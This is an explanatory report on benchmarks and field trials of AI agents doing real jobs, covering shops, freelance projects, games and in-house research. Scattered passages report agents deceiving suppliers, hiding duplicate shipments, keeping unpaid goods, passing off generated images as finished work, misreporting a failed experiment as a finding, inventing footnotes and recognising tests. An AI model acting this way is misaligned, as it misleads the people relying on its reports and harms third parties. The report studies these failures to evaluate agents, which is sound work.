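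Luna interviewed about 20 people, hired the staff, and wrote an attendance policy, which it then lost track of. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts over several months before Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded no issue. A person who read only Luna's reports would not have learned of the problem.

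Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and run them with real money. Eight of the first businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes the same day, had made between zero and four sales each, and all were losing money. These figures are early, but attracting customers is probably harder for an agent than ordering supplies, which it can do by email.

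### Whether simulated profits mean anything

An agent in a simulation can earn money in any way the program doesn't penalize. In Andon Labs' September runs, Opus 5.5 cited invented price histories to suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier might stop delivering or sue. Part of a high balance may therefore come from conduct that would ruin a real business.

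Agents can also recognise that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' account of a run by Claude Fable 5.2. The model recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales, but it ranked only 12th. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trick and a customer's complaint as a test question, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the simulation does contain dishonest suppliers, but its score may still be a poor guide to how it would run a shop it believed was real.

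The real shops partly answer this objection, because they show that these weaknesses are evidently not products of the simulator. Claudius served real Anthropic employees, whose requests for tungsten cubes were unscripted, and it still acted without checking facts, much as the simulated agents had with their deliveries. Luna's lost policy was a failure of coherence over months, with real wages at stake. But each real shop is a single case that nobody can repeat under the same conditions with another model. Andon Labs has begun copying the state of its real businesses into simulations, which it calls digital clones, to combine some of the realism of the shops with some of the repeatability of simulation.

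For now, Vending-Bench is a useful test of whether agents can keep a business in order for a year, but it is much less useful for predicting profit. Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 in the simulation. No agent has made a comparable return in a real shop, where it has to find customers, manage people and pay rent.

### Learning from practice

Learning from experience matters much more in a job than in a single task. A shop manager gradually learns which supplier is always late and which employee needs watching, and an employer accepts a slow first month because later months will be better. Deployed agents usually run on a model whose training has ended, so they carry lessons forward mainly through notes and summaries. An agent that learned well could catch up with people who already know a company's code or customers. METR's timings don't capture those people's advantage, because METR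 timed newcomers. But an agent that kept learning could also pick up dangerous abilities after its developer had finished testing it.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench to measure this kind of learning. Agents play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game with 21 objectives, 10 or 30 times. Each playthrough takes a person two to four hours. The agents can take notes, and only the last fifth of their games count. In July 2026, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player completes.

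The models' trouble was mostly tactical. In this game, damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, while an expert takes about 0.6 and gets some 15 rounds. The models also tried few different decks, though they could have used most of their games to experiment. A strategy guide written by an expert added only two to three and a half objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem.

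The July result is out of date. Epoch now calculates a learning score by taking an agent's best result in the last two of ten games and subtracting its best result when it gets only two games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in July these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models completed two to three more.

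GPT-6 Astra's results show why a higher score needs checking. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the summary on *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page for one of the benchmark's developers. Epoch banned the card because it let players avoid most of the game's strategy. The exploit was still a real discovery, and the best human player had used it too.

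Agents' notes remain a weak point. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions uncorrected and filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch chose not to make agents clean up their notes at regular intervals, because the benchmark is partly meant to measure whether they keep useful ones. Epoch also tried 18 games instead of ten, but stopped because the extra practice added little. People can need to play dozens of times to master the game.

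## Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

A freelancer usually starts a project knowing little about the client, so an agent's weakness at learning on the job should matter less in freelance work than in running a shop. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to test whether agents can complete freelance projects well enough for a paying client. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that the best of six agents met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%.

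### How the test works

Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. They rejected more than half of the 550 projects they received and added some from other sources, for a total of 240 projects in 23 fields. The largest fields include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work and about $144,000 in fees. Half took the professional at least 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to 28.9 hours.

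Each project consists of a written brief, the client's input files, and the deliverable, meaning the finished files that the professional handed over. The agent receives the brief and input files and produces its own deliverable. Three human evaluators compare the two and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of the agent's deliverables that they accept.

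The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, which score a deliverable by the share of listed requirements it meets. They found that a deliverable could meet the requirements and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, so high scores would have hidden many rejections.

The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every deliverable failed when the benchmark launched. Two people who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success by hand, and two of them reviewed 50 random projects and found no good work that the evaluators had rejected. The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents improve and their mistakes become harder to see.

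### Redesigning an apartment

One of the ten public projects came from a client who wanted to redesign an apartment. Brand and Burnham report that it took the freelancer 22 hours and was the most expensive of the ten. The client supplied a scan of the official floor plan, a close-up of the bathroom, photographs and some extra measurements. The brief asks for

- a clean digital tracing of the floor plan, to scale;
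- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, samples of the materials, and the 3D model behind the images;
- six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches, although the floor plan is metric;
- for the chosen layout, further plans for the lighting, the electrical outlets, the floor finishes and the installation of the toilet.

These pieces have to fit together. If the agent traces a wall in the wrong place, furniture that fits in the drawing may not fit in the real room.

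The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three models delivered in 2026 for a new bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the room, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was a misshapen block without surface textures. This was a silent failure, because a client who opened only the picture would have thought the work was done. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 produced more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best. A client still would not have accepted Fable 5's version as finished work, so it counts as a failure.

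The automation rate doesn't count that kind of partial progress. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also have evaluators compare two agents' deliverables and judge which is closer to completion. At launch, newer models generally did better than older ones in these comparisons, even though all the automation rates were close to zero.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The rates below come from the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public ranking maintained by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

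| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Manus and Opus 4.6 differ by only four projects, so the order of the early agents may be due to chance. The overall rise is far too large to be explained that way. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals, but a standard calculation gives a range of about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and about 1% to 5% for Manus.

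The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. Evaluators had then graded only 218 of its projects, because access to the model had been restricted. If it had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%. The July ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current agent may do better than 15.8%.

The rise reflects better test conditions as well as better models. At launch, agents had an hour per project by default and spent an average of $2.34. The 2026 models had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They ran in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with an added tool for controlling the screen, and a second agent criticised their work. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

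The Center for AI Safety has left a careful study of spending to future work, and it published results in the full new set-up only for new models. The existing results still limit how much of the rise in scores could come from scaffolds and budgets. Opus 4.5 scored under 4%, although Brand and Burnham report that it already had more software and a much longer time limit than the first agents. These two changes evidently did little for a model of that generation. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same time limit, and the 7.5 points between them make up more than half of the total rise of 13.3 points. Most of that gap probably reflects the model, since Fable 5 needed its larger budget mainly because its tokens cost more. Models and test conditions both changed over the other 5.8 points, so scaffolds and budgets could explain anywhere from a little to most of that part.

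The larger budgets also affect whether the work is worth buying. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950, while the average project in the test cost a client $633. It actually spent less, because most projects finished before reaching the limit, but a buyer would still have to pay somebody to find the 16 acceptable deliverables in every hundred. Early agents succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value.

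### What was wrong with the rejected work

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations of the launch agents. The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video that lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
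| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

Agents could have caught many of the incomplete and corrupted deliverables by opening the files before submitting them. Poor quality is harder to catch because the agent has to watch the video or inspect the building design as a client would. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially in architecture, games and web development.

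The successes came from fields where this matters less. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed advertisements and logos, wrote reports, and programmed interactive charts. In most of these projects, the agent could produce the result with a single tool or entirely in text or code.

The shares describe models from 2025, and some failures by newer models are subtler. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's image was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, which was noticeable only on a closer look. As such cases become more common, the person checking the work will need more time and expertise.

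### Longer projects are not harder here

On METR's software tasks, agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by the hours they took a professional, each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so a time horizon would describe the results badly. For example, the models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly. Yet they can take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

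One likely reason is that people often spend hours on work that isn't hard for an agent, or that isn't what makes it fail. Brand and Burnham suggest that the multimedia projects take people so long because they involve many fiddly details. A set of five short product animations for a pair of earbuds took 60 hours. An agent that cannot model the earbuds properly will fail whether the client wants one animation or five, while an agent that can model them may produce the other four with little extra work.

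The evidence is limited because even Fable 5 has only 38 successes across all the groups, the freelancers reported their own hours, and 16% of projects have no recorded time. The comparison also mixes fields, which can hide an effect of length within each field. In the following invented example, an agent's success rate halves in both fields as projects get longer, yet its overall rate rises.

| | Music transcription | Data dashboards | All projects |
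|---|---|---|---|
| Short projects | 10% of 80 | 60% of 20 | 20% of 100 |
| Long projects | 5% of 20 | 30% of 80 | 25% of 100 |

The overall rate rises because more of the long projects are dashboards, which are easier for this agent. A long animation may therefore still be harder for an agent than a short one. But a client with a mixed set of projects can't pick out the safe ones by their length, and the kind of work is a better guide.

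### An automated judge that accepted too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in the appropriate applications and decides whether a client would accept the new one. The researchers adjusted its strictness on four earlier agents until its acceptance rate was about equal to the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. They then gave it work from two models that they hadn't used in the adjustment.

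| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, and people accepted 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, about two thirds of the work the judge accepted was unacceptable. For Opus 4.8 the share is more than half, so a company that relied on this judge for quality control would send its customers mostly unacceptable work from either model.

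The Center for AI Safety explains that a judge needs the same skills as the agent whose work it judges. To expose GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, the judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its shapes, and agents are still poor at operating such software. The judge may also be too lenient on work that looks professional on the surface, because the researchers set its strictness using deliverables that were often obviously bad.

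The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). It can help a developer check whether a new version is better than the last one, but it can't reliably measure how often the work is good enough to sell. Using its scores for reinforcement learning would also be risky, because an agent trained to raise them could learn to produce more pictures like GPT-5.5's, which look finished but include nothing usable.

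### A critic for the agent's own work

The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own deliverables and rarely examined them critically, so it added a worker-critic loop. The critic reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing them with the brief. The worker then revises the deliverable until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety reports that the loop improved the results and allowed extra spending to produce better work, but it gives no figure for the improvement.

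Critics did not always help in the travel-planning experiments, where one critic made many unnecessary corrections to a strong model's work. A critic would probably help more with freelance deliverables because they contain many more real faults.

The critic also misses many problems. The researchers set the budget high enough for most projects to finish within it, and when a project finishes early, it is normally because the critic has approved the work. Yet people rejected 84% of Fable 5's deliverables, so the critic must have approved many that a client would refuse. It can report a missing file or a video that stops too soon, but it has much the same trouble with professional software as the automated judge. The critic's approval can therefore signal when to start human review, but it doesn't replace that review.

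### Why the same models do well on GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, also has experts compare a model's work with a professional's. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 71% of comparisons at its highest reasoning setting. The same model scored 2.5% on the RLI at a medium setting. The difference in reasoning effort is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

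RLI projects differ from GDPval tasks mainly in the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the result is usually a document or a spreadsheet. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. A model can reread the quotation and check the sums. RLI projects more often end in a video, a 3D model or a piece of music, which models are worse at both making and checking. They also take people about four times as long on average and often have many parts, and a client may reject the whole project because of one bad part.

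The choice of projects widens the gap further. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because models could already do much of it. They also needed projects that evaluators could judge on the spot in a web browser, which favours visual work. The RLI's low scores therefore do not describe all remote work, and neither do GDPval's high scores.

Two other tests fall between them:

| Test | Work | Typical human time | Who or what marks it | Best score |
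|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | People, against the professional's work | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | A language model, with a marking scheme | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 public tasks in 55 fields | Days or weeks for the original projects | A program, with hidden reference answers | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
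| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts, against the professional's work | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |

The scores come from different models and different months, so they can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty. But the two tests with scores from February 2026 again show that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, since models did much worse on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks than on GDPval's seven-hour ones. One reason may be that language models were used to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder. Brand and Burnham consider it unclear how much less like ordinary work this made them.

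### Berkeley's test of professional tasks

Researchers led by the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam to check predictions that agents would soon surpass people in almost all jobs, according to an interview with Yiyou Sun, one of its developers, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 250 experts contributed projects from their own work. Most tasks require the agent to use professional software through both the screen and written commands. An agent might have to lay out a circuit board or calculate legal fees from a billing register.

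When Agents' Last Exam launched in June 2026, agents fully completed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks on average. PYMNTS reported that leading systems completed about one task in four overall. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, lists much higher scores for the version current in November. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. First and fourth place are four tasks apart. The set of tasks also changed between versions, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

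Gemini 4 Carbon's average score with partial credit is 77.4%, so it often gets most of a task right without completing it. Partial work can be useful when someone else can finish it, as with a spreadsheet, but a circuit board with one wrong connection may not work at all.

These scores are also higher partly because the test leaves out open-ended tasks. Sun and colleagues accept only tasks whose results can be checked by a program or against a clear marking scheme. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original, but not "Design an RPG game with monsters", which has no defined correct answer. The RLI includes open-ended briefs, such as one for a casual web game with a calm atmosphere and satisfying sounds. As with Bun's port, an agent's job is easier when it can find the answers to most of its questions in a working original.

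### What a self-contained project leaves out

Brand and Burnham's objection that such tasks are too self-contained to show full automation also applies to the RLI. The agent hands over one result without showing the client a draft, and at launch the RLI's instructions included a rule against asking questions. The researchers also removed private details from the files, which may have simplified them.

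The objection is weaker for the RLI than for GDPval and APEX-Agents, as Brand and Burnham partly acknowledge. Freelancers often know little about the client's business, so a clean brief is fairly realistic. Real clients also paid for most of these projects, while experts invented the tasks in the other two tests.

The automation rate also measures only work that an agent completes without a client's feedback, so it may underestimate how much an agent could do for a client willing to review drafts. A client who saw Fable 5's ring could ask for better prongs, and the second version might be acceptable. In the travel and shopping experiments, agents repaired many more of their plans when they were told exactly what was wrong. The time saved would depend on how many rounds of correction each project needs, which the RLI does not measure.

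However, the briefs help the agents, because Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each one contained everything necessary, while real clients often leave out something important. The researchers also excluded projects that depend on talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. They accept that an agent could score 100% on the RLI and still do worse than people at that kind of work.

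## Everyday research work at Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google

Research staff mostly can't work from a clear brief, as freelancers often can. They rely on unwritten knowledge shared with colleagues, use tools that break, and start on questions before anyone knows whether there is an answer. Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google have all given agents this kind of work and published some of the results.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

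In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho describes trying to get agents to do three of his own tasks in February 2026. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much time as he could spare in ordinary work. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result.

| Task | What the agent produced | When Ho gives success a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
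| Rebuild the web page for Epoch's model of the economy | A working page with badly wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results that Ho supplied | A readable article with so many small errors that he would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter | The main text in the newsletter, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

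The first task resembles the Bun port in that a working original existed. Ho gave the agent the academic paper behind the model, the original page and the range of each setting. But he did not supply a large set of tests, and the agent delivered a page with wrong numbers.

Ho gave the agent about forty comments on the article over two rounds, and it fixed some problems but introduced others. The third task takes Ho about two hours and needs no expertise, but at one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent a garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

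### Epoch's larger test

These agents are now several generations old. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, repeated the exercise in October with six leading models and five categories of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch scored the results with rubrics listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent.

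Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The Remote Labor Index gave up rubrics because work that would be rejected could still score highly. Epoch kept rubrics but counts a task as failed unless it gets full marks.

An agent that scores 65% can save less than 65% of the labour, because some requirements are much easier to meet than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. A researcher who receives such a suggestion still has most of the work to do.

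One task was to run a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text they could produce in each run, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

This error could easily mislead someone who read only the conclusions. If a model gets 70% of its completed runs right, but 22% of its runs never finish and count as wrong, its score drops to 55%. Models that write more before answering would probably lose the most, so the experiment might rank a better model below a worse one. An experienced researcher who saw so many empty answers would suspect the set-up and rerun the trial with a higher limit.

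Agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic, but it produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one. But Fable 5.1 usually gets a basic chart-making task right on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks once agents can do them lowers the average, so 65% understates how well agents do across all the work that Epoch first considered.

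Kirgis and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) found a similar split between execution and judgment in two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Although two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, the original authors knew the questions well enough to see faults that a general rubric might miss. The agents are also unlikely to have seen the answers in training, because the work was unpublished.

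### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI has data on many more tasks, taken from its researchers' ordinary use of coding agents. Under the method it explained in September 2026, an automated classifier, itself an agent, judges whether the coding agent succeeded at each task. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

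Nobody timed people doing these tasks, whereas METR does so for most of its suite. The exclusions probably also remove a lot of judgment work, because the value of a research plan, for instance, may stay uncertain for months. "Researcher" here means everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI's September figures counted tasks as successes even if a human had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI's second report, published on 18 November, counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For example, if an agent finishes 60% of its tasks but needs help with half of those, its success rate is 60% by the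 September standard and 30% by the November one.

The distinction also matters for OpenAI's claim in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail most long tasks when it works alone. In October agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, up from 13% in March, and 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%.

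Averages over all kinds of work hide large differences. The table combines figures from TechRadar, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are particular tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success rate |
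|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of code, even though coding is supposed to be what agents do best. Software that runs a large model has to be fast and work across many machines, and some faults probably appear only under heavy use. A program can check such code, but the check may be slow and expensive. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, mostly means reading figures and noticing when one looks wrong. The kinds of work may also differ in length, which would explain part of the spread in rates.

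### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, a figure he adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

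Part of the contrast with METR's headline figures comes from the success rate used, since Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. For a closer comparison, one can apply METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, treating every task as if its length were the logarithmic midpoint of its range (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

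| OpenAI's agents, working unaided | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

These are rough calculations from four rounded percentages, and OpenAI did not publish them. The October value matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes an adjustment and this one does not. The 80% values are less certain than the 50% values because they lie far below the lengths of the tasks used to calculate them. For Opus 4.6, METR's curve predicted more failures on short tasks than the model had, and the same may be true here.

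The table only partly supports Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing slowly. The horizon at 80% success hardly grew in seven months, but the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported for verifiable tasks. Naam is right that employers who need reliable work have gained little from this growth, though the agents improved substantially on long tasks that they used to fail almost every time.

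Naam's largest gaps come from comparing the office data with projections. He uses the rule of thumb that links an 80% horizon to a general ability score, and gets horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The OpenAI comparison implies a projected horizon of almost nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon he gives from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's horizon. OpenAI's staff were probably using stronger models by October, so the true gap may be larger than 15-fold, but nobody has measured it.

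### Why the figures differ so much

Familiarity with the code could explain most of the gap. If the tenfold estimate that Naam cites is right, a task that takes METR's newcomers nine hours would take the usual researcher under an hour. This would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about 3, and Google's 41 to about 4. The explanation works only if the estimated times are for people who already know the code. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take, and if that means a newcomer, familiarity would explain none of the gap.

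Vague and impossible requests lower the success rate no matter how capable the agent is. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system. If one request in five cannot be fulfilled, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. The next table repeats the October calculation, assuming such requests are equally common at every task length.

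| Share of requests that nobody could fulfil | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 15 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4 hours 10 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 80% horizon stays under an hour even with a high share of impossible requests, so they can explain only part of the gap. Naam has already corrected his 16-minute figure for them, so they can't raise it much further. He says uncertainty about the size of the correction doesn't change his main conclusions.

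Broken tools have a similar effect. METR repairs its scaffold before testing, but a company's agents have to work with whatever tools are running that day. OpenAI's systems were unusually disrupted in this period. After its agents attacked another company in July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. Its teams had to rearrange their work. These changes may have caused some of the failures to launch training runs, for example. An employer still has to count such failures because the work did not get done.

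The choice of tasks could push the success rates in either direction. Researchers presumably delegate work they expect an agent to handle, which makes the agent look better than it would on a random sample of their work. As agents improve, people may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise since March. For example, at the rates in OpenAI's table, an agent would succeed on 52% of its tasks if half were monitoring training runs and half were writing code for running models. If monitoring rose to three quarters of its tasks, the figure would rise to 66% without any change in the agent.

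The kind of work can matter as much as all the other factors combined. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI's researchers mostly use coding agents, so the finding doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that two benchmarks can differ by as much as Naam's gap even when neither involves office work.

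METR's figure in hours and Naam's in minutes can therefore both be reasonable readings of their data. Naam's is more useful to someone managing work like OpenAI's, because they can't remove the vague requests or choose a newcomer for comparison.

### Why researchers use agents that often fail

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and briefing the agent and checking its result takes half an hour. At a 46% success rate, the agent saves an average of 1.4 hours of work, so the researcher gains almost an hour after briefing and checking, even if every failed attempt is worthless. The gain disappears if briefing and checking take an hour and a half, or if a wrong result gets past the check and ruins a week of later work. TechRadar notes that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort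 to correct.

OpenAI's staff evidently think the trade is worthwhile. In October the median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of the team's computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than have a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll answers, unlike the usage figures, describe hypothetical choices, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents.

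Agents have also replaced some of the help researchers used to get from one another. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. But high-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents wrote between January and August.

For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his or her own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Staff complained that agents lack "research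 taste". One researcher thought people still had better ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

If agents mainly help people work faster, research as a whole could speed up a great deal even if agents' success rate when working alone stays modest. METR looked for such an effect inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

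METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

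METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but it calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, according to quotations in the newsletter thezvi. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

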